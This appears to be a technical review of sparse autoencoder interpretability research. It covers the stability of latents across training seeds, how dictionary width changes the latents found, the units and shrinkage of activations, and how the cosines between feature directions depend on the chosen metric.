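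Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found that TopK SAEs had a mean cosine of about 0.80 after one-to-one matching. They also asked a language model to rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions of matched latents were. Pairs with cosines above 0.58, 83 per cent of the total, scored 8.3 on average, while pairs with cosines below 0.11 scored 1.7.

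The difference in measures explains only part of the gap between these two studies. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average cosine was 0.72 for pairs on which the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the overall mean is also below 0.80. Paulo and Belrose also used twice as many latents as Song and colleagues, and a different part of the model. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their result is better evidence of how much agreement is possible than of how much is typical.

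Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, again changing only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. Latents varied widely around this average, with 52 per cent reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs and 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent.

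They called the first group stable and the second unstable. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. The researchers compensated for this difference by removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

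In a control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared across separately trained SAEs fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the latents could still score well. The agreement between SAEs on the trained model therefore depends on something the model learned, and a latent with a high-scoring description may not reappear in another SAE.

Nelson and colleagues tested whether better SAEs would agree more. They first generated 768-dimensional data from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine similarity of only 0.61 across seeds. A modified version allowed negative activations, used the multi-round encoder, and penalized similar directions among latents that fire together. It reached 0.999, and its firing patterns overlapped by 0.997.

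The same changes did not solve the problem on Pythia-160M:

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine | Overlap of firing patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the multi-round encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The version with the best reconstruction had the worst agreement on both measures. The ordinary SAEs had a mean cosine of 0.81, but they agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active latents per token. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimization, with different runs getting stuck in different solutions. Unlike the synthetic data, real activations may also not be sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions.

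An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its dictionary stabilises. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one common design, only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens. After 50 million, 29 per cent did, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. But more training does not remove all the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

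The studies of TopK SAEs on language models can now be put side by side:

| Study | Model and number of latents | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match at 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder match at 0.7 | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Encoder and decoder match at 0.7 | Under 2% |
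| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Nearest decoder direction at 0.7 | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 4,096 | Mean decoder cosine | 0.81 |

The first three rows use the same rule but range from under 2 to 42 per cent, so the result depends on the training recipe and the model as well as the measure.

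The studies also disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that under 1 per cent of latents were unstable in ReLU SAEs, compared with 5 to 12 per cent in TopK SAEs, though the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more stable, partly because many latents in their ReLU SAEs hardly ever fired, which lowered the mean.

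### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

An unstable latent may have no counterpart in another SAE even though both SAEs represent the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions along which one SAE's unstable latents vary, then measuring how well those directions describe another SAE's unstable latents. The first SAE's directions described them almost as well as the second SAE's own, so the two sets of unstable latents occupied largely the same subspace even though the individual latents differed.

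The subspace of the unstable latents effectively uses about 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 80 per cent for stable latents. A random subspace of 475 dimensions would capture about 62 per cent of the squared length of a typical direction. The match between SAEs is therefore more informative for smaller numbers of main directions, where it also holds.

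The result resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis. The covariances of the six mental tests fixed the factor plane but not the axes within it, and two SAEs can likewise learn different sets of latents within the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example to show how this can happen despite sparsity. Their data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time and often failed to match any one true feature. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself better than chance. As in the time-of-day example, sparsity does not fix the directions within a plane.

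The analogy is imperfect because rotated factors fit the covariances equally well, whereas different choices of latents within the subspace only need similar losses for the initial weights to determine which one training finds. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their example shows a possible cause of instability, not that every unstable latent arises this way. Where the analogy does apply, a claim about the whole subspace can be repeatable even when a claim about any single latent in it is not.

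### Wider dictionaries and canonical units

The dispute over stability is partly about whether SAEs can find a model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into simpler ones). They argue that SAEs fail this standard because the latents change with dictionary size.

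"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" first uses a method called SAE stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. A drop in error means the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and a rise means it duplicates something already there. The paper applies this method to SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

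The second method tests whether latents are atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE broke the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. But the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition misses a large share of what distinguishes the latents.

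Peng and colleagues propose instead that models have atomic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones.

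Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. SAE directions thus depend less on the choice of text than principal components do, although many still change.

Both sets of results can be true because they compare small and large dictionaries in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues start from the larger dictionary and look for latents that the smaller one lacks. If one dictionary has twice as many latents as the other, one-to-one matching must leave at least half of the larger one's latents unmatched. Peng and colleagues start from the smaller dictionary and look for latents that also appear in the larger one. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or about 2 per cent of a dictionary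 with 131,072. Nearly all of a small dictionary's latents can therefore appear in a large one whose other latents are new or unstable.

The share of matching latents can also fall while their number rises. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents and concluded that SAEs diverge as they grow. But 30 per cent of the 131,000 latents on Llama were shared, which is about 39,000, more than all the latents in their SAE on Pythia. Wider SAEs have room for many rare features, which separate runs tend to learn differently. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Those two groups were small, but the average also rose steadily across the large groups between them, from 0.74 to 0.89.

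Separately trained SAEs can disagree even when each has found the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 features and trained SAEs with 160 latents. The 80 latents that best matched the true features had a mean cosine of 0.95 with them, but the SAEs had a mean cosine of only 0.77 with one another. The second average also includes the 80 surplus latents, whose directions the data do not determine. With only 80 latents for 800 features, the mean cosine was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between SAEs.

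Researchers still disagree about what happens to broad features in large dictionaries. According to Leask and colleagues, the sparsity penalty favours combinations, such as one latent for blue squares instead of separate latents for blue and square. Peng and colleagues predict that these combinations are temporary and that the broad features return once the dictionary is large enough. In one test, the latent for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as latents for "ab", "ap" and so on appeared, then became accurate again in the largest SAEs.

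That recovery may depend on sparsity as much as on width. Peng and colleagues increased the number of active latents from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in their largest, and the temporary loss disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs 128 as well. Leask and colleagues' SAEs on GPT-2 used about 35 to 44 active latents at every width, so their larger dictionaries may have been more likely to combine features. But Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found that allowing more active latents reduced agreement between seeds in TopK SAEs.

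Peng and colleagues' evidence comes from embedding models, so it may not apply to the residual streams that most of the other studies examine. Their theorem guarantees much less than they observed. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered is proportional to the square root of the dictionary size. For 4,096 latents, that is 64 times an unknown constant. The results support a common core of repeatable features, but neither the theorem nor the experiments show that a complete list of atomic features exists. Paulo and Belrose describe an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", which is compatible with a common core as long as the phrase refers to the dictionary as a whole.

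### Attempts to make SAEs agree

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the percentage of strictly matched latents across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the percentage counts only latents that survived training, and about 90 per cent did not. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained. Thirty-five per cent of these is about 600, while 2 per cent of the original dictionary is about 330, so the number of matched latents rose much less than the percentage did.

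The surviving latents were more useful for steering. Among latents with a valid description, steering succeeded 13 per cent of the time with the penalty and 6 per cent without it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from choosing a better dictionary size, but they did not test this by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents.

Pooling latents from several runs keeps the dictionary large. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and used the 16,384 that reappeared most often to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and performed competitively on standard benchmarks, though some of the selected latents drifted towards less repeatable directions during this training. The method requires training several SAEs and cannot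 correct errors that all the runs share.

*Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder varying separately, and reports that aligning them during training improves agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. According to the paper, the Archetypal SAE, an earlier remedy that restricts dictionary directions to mixtures of data points, appeared more stable because its runs started with the same initial weights.

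SAEs that start from the same weights may agree for that reason, so a test of stability needs independent initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its published Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped another group find matching latents in adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

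## Is the size of a feature's activation a fact about the model?

Even if every training run found the same directions, activation sizes would depend on a choice of units. We can't tell from an activation of 12 whether a latent fires strongly, because we can rescale the SAE's parameters so that the same activation becomes 0.12 or 1,200. This rescaling doesn't change the ratios between one latent's activations on different inputs, or the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction.

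### A separate unit for every latent

Take latent j of a ReLU SAE, with encoder row w_j, offset b_j and dictionary column d_j. Choose any positive number c, multiply w_j and b_j by c, and divide d_j by c. Then

z′_j = ReLU(c w_j·x + c b_j) = c ReLU(w_j·x + b_j) = c z_j

z′_j d′_j = (c z_j)(d_j / c) = z_j d_j

The latent's activation changes by a factor of c, but its contribution to the SAE's output stays the same, so the output does too. Each latent can have its own c, so an SAE with 16,384 latents has 16,384 activation scales that can be chosen independently.

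If researchers don't fix the scale of a feature's activations, the initial weights and the optimizer determine it. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) derives a quantity for each hidden unit of a ReLU autoencoder, the squared length of its decoder column minus that of its encoder row. Gradient descent on the reconstruction error with infinitely small steps would never change this quantity, so the scale would carry over from the initial weights. In actual runs, the decoder columns ended up longer than the encoder rows, which makes the activations smaller.

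The same rescaling works for the JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced to SAEs. Each latent has a positive threshold θ_j. Its activation equals the pre-activation w_j·x + b_j if that is above θ_j, and is zero otherwise. Multiplying θ_j, the encoder row w_j and the offset b_j by c keeps the latent firing on the same inputs.

Rescaling a JumpReLU SAE to unit-length columns also requires rescaling its thresholds, which is easy to forget. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives formulas for the rescaling but doesn't include one for the new threshold. Suppose a latent has a column of length 4 and a threshold of 0.5. A pre-activation of 0.3 leaves it inactive. Rescaling turns 0.3 into 1.2, so the latent would wrongly activate unless the threshold also rises to 2.

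In a TopK SAE, rescaling a single latent can change the output, because the SAE keeps only the k latents with the largest pre-activations. Suppose k = 1 and two latents with unit-length decoder columns d_1 and d_2 have pre-activations of 3 and 2. The SAE keeps the first and returns 3d_1. If we double the second latent's encoder row and halve its decoder column, the pre-activations become 3 and 4, so the SAE keeps the second and returns 2d_2. Only rescaling all latents by the same factor is guaranteed to leave the selection unchanged.

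*Llama Scope* restores the freedom to rescale latents by multiplying each pre-activation by the length of the latent's decoder column before choosing the top k. Rescaling a latent doesn't change this product, so it doesn't change which latents are chosen. After training, *Llama Scope* replaces the top-k selection with a fixed threshold, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE.

### Zero, and twice as much

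Rescaling a latent multiplies all its activations by the same number, which preserves their zeros and ratios. Activations therefore have a ratio scale, as length and weight do. If a latent's activation is 6 on one passage and 3 on another, it is twice as active on the first in any unit. How often it fires doesn't depend on the unit either.

Sparsity usually fixes the zero of a latent's activation. We could add 1 to every activation of latent j and subtract d_j from the decoder offset without changing the reconstruction, but the latent would then fire on every token. The exception is a feature that is present about half the time at a constant strength. An SAE could represent its presence or its absence equally sparsely, so which state counts as zero is a convention.

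Any ranking of different latents by activation size, however, depends on a normalization convention. Suppose a latent for French has an activation of 6 and a latent for legal language has an activation of 3. Rescaling the legal latent by 10 raises its activation to 30 and leaves the French latent at 6, which reverses their order.

### Conventions that fix the unit

The basic sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the activations, stops working if nothing fixes the scale of each latent's activation. Dividing a latent's encoder row and offset by 100 and multiplying its decoder column by 100 cuts its penalty by 99 per cent without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues point out that training could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking activations and growing columns in this way, without making the code any sparser.

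The usual remedy is to hold every dictionary column at length 1. Gerasimov and colleagues reset the columns to this length during training and remove the part of each column's gradient that points along the column, since it would only change the length. Paulo and Belrose note that this constraint eliminates the rescaling symmetry. Each latent's activation then equals the length of its contribution to the reconstruction.

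Another remedy is to let the columns have any length and change the penalty to

λ(z_1‖d_1‖ + z_2‖d_2‖ + … + z_m‖d_m‖).

The sparsity penalty Σ_j z_j‖d_j‖ doesn't change when a latent's activation z_j is multiplied by a positive constant and its decoder vector d_j is divided by the same constant. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adopted this penalty and described it as probably the most important improvement in its training method. Because z_j alone has no fixed scale under this penalty, the update treats z_j‖d_j‖ as the activation.

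For a ReLU SAE, fixing the decoder columns at unit length and weighting the penalty by column length allow the same solutions with the same losses, because we can rescale any SAE with free columns to unit-length columns without changing its output or its weighted penalty. The two remedies can still lead to different latents, since the optimizer takes different steps. Anthropic's earlier method, which used unit-length columns, often produced many dead or nearly identical latents when the dictionary was large. Its newer method, which uses the weighted penalty, improved on this but changed other things too, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

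Researchers can also convert the SAE to unit-length columns after training:

d_j becomes d_j / ‖d_j‖

w_j becomes ‖d_j‖ w_j

b_j becomes ‖d_j‖ b_j

Both Anthropic and *Llama Scope* do this. It is latent rescaling with c equal to the column's length, so the output stays the same.

Penalties on the weights can also set the unit of a feature's activation. Jedryszek and Crook penalize the squared encoder and decoder weights. If nothing else in the loss depends on the unit, this penalty is smallest when each encoder row is as long as its decoder column. If the decoder columns are fixed at length 1, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant, and only the encoder's part has an effect.

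Some constraints on the weights leave the scale of a feature's activation undetermined. For example, *Aligned Training* requires w_j·d_j = 1 for every latent, but multiplying one vector by c and dividing the other by c leaves this product unchanged.

One can divide each latent's activations by their largest value in a reference dataset. This lets one display latents on a common scale from 0 to 1, but it removes information about their relative sizes. If one latent's contributions reach a length of 50 and another's reach 2, a value of 0.5 means a length of 25 for the first and 1 for the second. The values also depend on the dataset, since adding one passage that doubles a latent's maximum would halve all of that latent's other values.

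| Convention | What an activation of 0.5 means |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing definite without the column's length |
| Unit-length columns, during or after training | A contribution of length 0.5 |
| Penalty weighted by column length, columns left free | A contribution of length 0.5‖d_j‖ |
| Division by the maximum | Half the latent's largest activation on the reference dataset |

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and say that researchers must record how they normalized the decoder, because normalization changes the scale of the activations. The scale also changes the effect of setting an activation to a fixed nonzero value such as 5, but not the effect of doubling it or setting it to zero.

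### The length of a contribution

The length of a contribution, z_j‖d_j‖, is the same under any of these conventions, provided researchers keep the information needed to calculate it. The square of this length is sometimes called the contribution's energy. The average energy over many tokens measures how much a latent contributes overall, counting both how often and how strongly it fires.

Contributions can overlap, so their energies do not always add up to the squared length of their sum. For example, contributions with lengths 3 and 4 have energies of 9 and 16. If they are perpendicular, their sum has a squared length of 25. If the cosine between them is 0.5, the squared length is 37, and if it is −0.5, it is 13.

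A latent's contribution to the activation vector can be long without having a large effect on the model. In a preliminary experiment in its 2024 update, Anthropic set latent activations to zero or doubled them, and compared the resulting rise in the model's loss with the rise from other perturbations of the same length. The results generally supported the idea that the latents' directions influence the output unusually strongly, so the effect depends on direction as well as length.

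### What the length still depends on

Contribution lengths depend on the scale of the activation vectors. Multiplying the whole residual stream by 2 doesn't change what the model computes, but it doubles the length of every contribution once we adjust the SAE to match. For an RMSNorm model, the ratio between the lengths of two contributions in the residual stream stays the same, because the other changes that preserve the model's computation are rotations. These ratios can change for an SAE trained on an attention head's values, where any invertible matrix is permitted. For example, we can stretch one latent's direction by a factor of 10 and leave another's unchanged.

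The scale also varies between layers, because residual-stream vectors usually get longer as each block adds to them. A contribution of length 5 is a tenth the length of a vector of length 50 but a hundredth the length of one of length 500. Dividing the contribution's length by the length of x gives a fairer comparison. This ratio stays the same under the layer-by-layer rescaling that Mazaheri used, which can change the relative lengths of contributions at different layers without changing the model's function.

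Many SAE recipes rescale the activation vectors before training. Anthropic multiplies a dataset by one constant so that the average vector length is √n, which is meant to give λ the same meaning for models of different sizes. *Llama Scope* also uses one constant per site, but reverses the scaling afterwards, so its published activations are in the original units of each layer. Neither method changes the ratios between one latent's activations.

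Normalizing each token separately can change those ratios, and even their order. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each vector's coordinates and then scale the vector to length 1. Suppose a latent has activations of 0.2 and 0.4 on two tokens whose vectors had lengths of 50 and 20 before scaling. In the original units, its contributions have lengths of 10 and 8, so its contribution is larger on the first token even though its activation is larger on the second.

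Other preprocessing changes the unit by a different amount in each direction. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve differential equations, first standardizes each neuron, so lengths are in standard deviations. It also holds the dictionary columns at length 1, so that a larger activation "unambiguously means a stronger activation of that direction". This is correct for a single latent, but when two latents are compared, the one with the larger activation may contribute less in the network's own units. For example, if two latents each write to a different neuron, and those neurons have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, activations of 2 and 3 contribute 20 and 0.3.

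Whitening, which transforms the data to have the same variance in every direction, also changes the size of activations. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the baseline SAEs for Gemma-2-2B use whitened inputs and multiply activations by column length. Their activations therefore aren't directly comparable to those of an SAE trained on unwhitened vectors, even if both have unit-length columns.

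These choices also affect what the SAE learns, because squared error counts errors of the same size equally in every direction. On unwhitened data, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 contributes 100 times as much variance as one with a standard deviation of 1, so reconstructing it well reduces the loss more. Whitening gives the two directions equal variance. Neither approach accounts for how much later layers use each direction.

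### Long vectors and strong activations

Even when the unit is fixed, a latent may be more active on one token than another only because the first token's activation vector is longer. The encoder computes w_j·x + b_j, which depends on both the length and the direction of x. Suppose w_j·x is 3 and b_j is −2, so the activation is 1. Doubling x raises the activation to 6 − 2 = 4, although the direction of x hasn't changed and an RMSNorm layer would give almost the same output for both vectors.

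In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that standard SAEs detect a quantity that the model discards. They found that swapping the directions of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens changed the model's output distribution 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

They then trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B with an encoder that can learn how much to depend on length. It computes

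‖x‖^a cos(x, w_j),

up to a scale and an offset, with x measured from the decoder offset. With a = 0 only the direction matters, and with a = 1 the score depends on length as in a standard encoder. Training settled on a ≈ 0.26. Reconstruction was about as good as with the standard encoder, but the accuracy of probes that read a single latent rose from 66.7 to 80.8 per cent.

A vector's length still matters somewhat to the model, because later blocks add their own vectors to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one. Probes for sentiment also worked better with the standard encoder. Even so, these results weaken the case for inferring from a large activation that the concept is strongly present, especially on tokens with unusually long vectors.

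### Shrinkage

The sparsity penalty makes activations too small, and no choice of unit corrects this. Suppose a feature is present with strength g, and a latent with a unit-length column in exactly the right direction represents it with activation a. The loss is

(g − a)² + λa,

which is smallest at a = g − λ/2, or at zero if g is below λ/2. With λ = 1, strengths of 4, 2 and 0.4 become activations of 3.5, 1.5 and 0. The first feature strength was twice the second, but the ratio of the activations is 2.33. The latent's activations still have a ratio scale, but their ratios are no longer those of the feature.

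The penalty weighted by column length gives the same result, with z_j‖d_j‖ in place of a. Rescaling the latent afterwards multiplies its activation and divides its column by the same factor, so the length of its contribution doesn't change and remains too short.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and measured the effect in Pythia-70m. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the original vectors. They then gave each latent an adjustable multiplier between encoder and decoder and trained these multipliers without the penalty. This removed about 16 per cent of the increase in perplexity caused by replacing the activations with reconstructions. Adjusting the dictionary columns as well removed 24 per cent.

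A single multiplier can't fully undo a subtraction. In the example, restoring 3.5 to 4 requires a factor of 1.14, while restoring 1.5 to 2 requires 1.33. Adding λ/2 to the encoder offset would restore both, but the latent would then also fire on inputs where it should be inactive. When Wright and Sharkey adjusted the encoder without the penalty, the codes became much less sparse. The simple formula is also incomplete. It predicts that the correction doesn't depend on how often a latent fires, but latents that fired more often needed larger corrections.

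*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes the Gated SAE, in which one part of the encoder determines whether each latent fires and another calculates its activation if it does. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first part. An additional loss term penalizes poor reconstruction from the first part's values alone, which trains that part to detect useful latents.

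Gated SAEs' reconstructions had almost no average bias in length, while those of standard SAEs became shorter as λ increased. In a one-layer model, the researchers corrected the sizes in a standard SAE without changing its encoder or decoder directions. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap with Gated SAEs, which suggests that the penalty also led the standard SAE to learn worse directions.

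A JumpReLU SAE penalizes the number of active latents instead of their sizes. In the example with one feature, activating at full strength adds λ to the loss and staying at zero adds g², so the latent should activate when g is above √λ. With λ = 1, strengths of 4 and 2 are unchanged, but 0.4 still becomes zero. Anthropic's 2025 method uses a penalty that levels off as a latent's contribution grows, λ tanh(4z_j‖d_j‖). When the contribution's length, z_j‖d_j‖, is 1, the penalty's pull towards zero is only about 0.1 per cent as strong as when the length is close to zero, so it mainly shrinks weak activations.

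TopK SAEs have no penalty that would shrink activations. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by fixing the dictionary and the set of active latents for each input, then finding the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were larger on average than the encoder's activations for ReLU SAEs, but not for TopK SAEs.

An SAE can avoid shrinkage on average and still get sizes wrong on some inputs. Naihin and Stambler's standard SAE used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Like TopK, BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, yet on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, the SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the vectors.

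## Do the angles between features mean anything?

Researchers often use the cosine between two decoder directions to measure how similar two features are. Latent rescaling can't change this cosine, since it alters only the length of a dictionary column. But the cosine depends on how we measure lengths and angles in activation space. In the residual stream, all copies of a model that compute the same function give the same cosines, but at several other sites their cosines can differ greatly.

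### Stretching an axis

The cosine between two dictionary columns is

cos(d_i, d_j) = d_i·d_j / (‖d_i‖ ‖d_j‖).

A change of activation basis turns each column d into Ad, so the dot product becomes

(Ad_i)·(Ad_j) = d_iᵀ(AᵀA)d_j.

If A is a rotation, AᵀA is the identity matrix, so the dot product, lengths and cosine all stay the same. An overall scale cancels out of the cosine. Other invertible matrices change at least some cosines.

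For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the second axis threefold leaves (1, 0) unchanged but turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.32. Shrinking it threefold instead turns (1, 1) into (1, 0.33), and the cosine rises to 0.95. A suitable matrix can give two non-parallel directions any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

Mathematicians call AᵀA a metric because it determines how to compute lengths and angles. Stretching the vectors with A and taking ordinary cosines gives the same result as computing the cosines of the original vectors with the metric AᵀA.

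Stretching the queries, keys or values of an attention head leaves the model's output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to compensate. The same is true of the hidden neurons of ReLU and SwiGLU MLPs, if the stretch is along the neuron axes. It is also true of vectors taken just after a normalizer's gains, because doubling one gain can be offset by halving the weights that read that coordinate. In the residual stream, only rotations and a single overall scaling can be offset in this way, so stretching it amounts to choosing another metric, which may be reasonable but needs a justification.

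*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the freedom to apply any invertible matrix extends to all hidden layers because of the residual stream and the linearity of matrix multiplication. The paper overlooks the normalizers, which rule out stretching.

Queries and keys show that this freedom can matter in practice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of an attention head's stored keys according to the cosines between them. Two copies of a model that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different keys. Yao and colleagues propose a distance that avoids this,

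d(k_1, k_2)² = the average of (q·(k_1 − k_2))² over the queries q.

This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It is the same in every equivalent copy because queries and keys transform in opposite ways, and the two transformations cancel in the score.

A researcher can still report cosines between keys as facts about one trained copy. Yao and colleagues accept such claims, but say that broader claims need evidence that the same geometry recurs across seeds and training runs.

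### The metric in the training loss

Stretching the activations can also change which dictionary an SAE learns. If we multiply the activations by a matrix A and transform the SAE to match, its codes stay the same, but its error changes from x − x̂ to A(x − x̂). Yao and colleagues point out that A preserves the squared length of every possible error only if AᵀA is the identity.

Suppose an SAE has one latent and no offsets, and the data contain two equally common features that never occur together. One adds (2, 0) to the activation vector and the other adds (0, 1). Missing the first feature gives a squared error of 4 and missing the second gives a squared error of 1, so the SAE learns the first. If we stretch the second axis threefold, the second feature adds (0, 3) and missing it gives a squared error of 9, so the SAE learns the second feature instead.

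The rule that dictionary columns have length 1 also depends on the metric. Stretching the space lengthens some columns more than others, so resetting them all to length 1 increases some latents' activations more than others. This changes how heavily the sparsity penalty falls on each latent.

An experimenter who knows A can undo both effects by applying A⁻¹ before measuring errors and column lengths. The metric also stops mattering for the error term if the reconstruction is exact, since zero error is zero in every metric. This is why the uniqueness theorems for exact sparse codes can be stated without specifying a metric. Trained SAEs leave substantial errors, so the metric affects which errors remain.

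### Pairings that need no metric

Some products of two vectors stay the same under every invertible change of activation basis. An encoder row w_i becomes w_i A⁻¹, while a decoder column d_j becomes Ad_j, so

(w_i A⁻¹)(Ad_j) = w_i·d_j.

This number is how much latent i's pre-activation rises when we add latent j's decoder direction, d_j, to x. For the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), suppose the encoder rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Then w_1·d_2 = 1 − 1 = 0, so the second latent does not interfere with the first, even though their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. After the threefold stretch, w_1 is (1, −1/3) and d_2 is (1, 3), so w_1·d_2 is still zero.

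The cosine between an encoder row and a decoder column does not have this property, because the lengths of the two vectors change. In the same example, the cosine between w_1 and d_1 rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Rescaling the latents multiplies w_i·d_j by c_i/c_j, so it can change the pairing between different latents. Neither kind of change affects the product (w_i·d_j)(w_j·d_i).

We can also multiply a decoder column by the output matrix W_U, which turns the final vector into a score for each token. The product W_U d_j lists how latent j would change these scores if its contribution reached the output directly, ignoring the final normalizer. Rewriting the model turns W_U into W_U A⁻¹ and d_j into A d_j, so the product stays the same. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the model's probabilities, so only differences between scores matter, such as how much more the latent raises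 "queen" than "king".

The same distinction applies to probe weights, which transform like encoder rows, and steering vectors, which transform like decoder columns. Both are lists of n numbers, so researchers sometimes take the cosine between them, or add probe weights to the activations as if they were a steering vector. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule can convert one kind of vector into the other consistently under every invertible change of basis. Under rotations alone, the two transform the same way, so their cosine is consistent in the residual stream.

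### Cosines in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. One common training objective penalizes only the product of the two learned matrices. We can then multiply one coordinate of every user vector by a nonzero number and divide the same coordinate of every item vector by it without changing the predictions or the loss.

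Using this freedom stretches the axes of the item vectors, which changes the cosines between them. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted scaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that several reasonable scalings gave very different item similarities.

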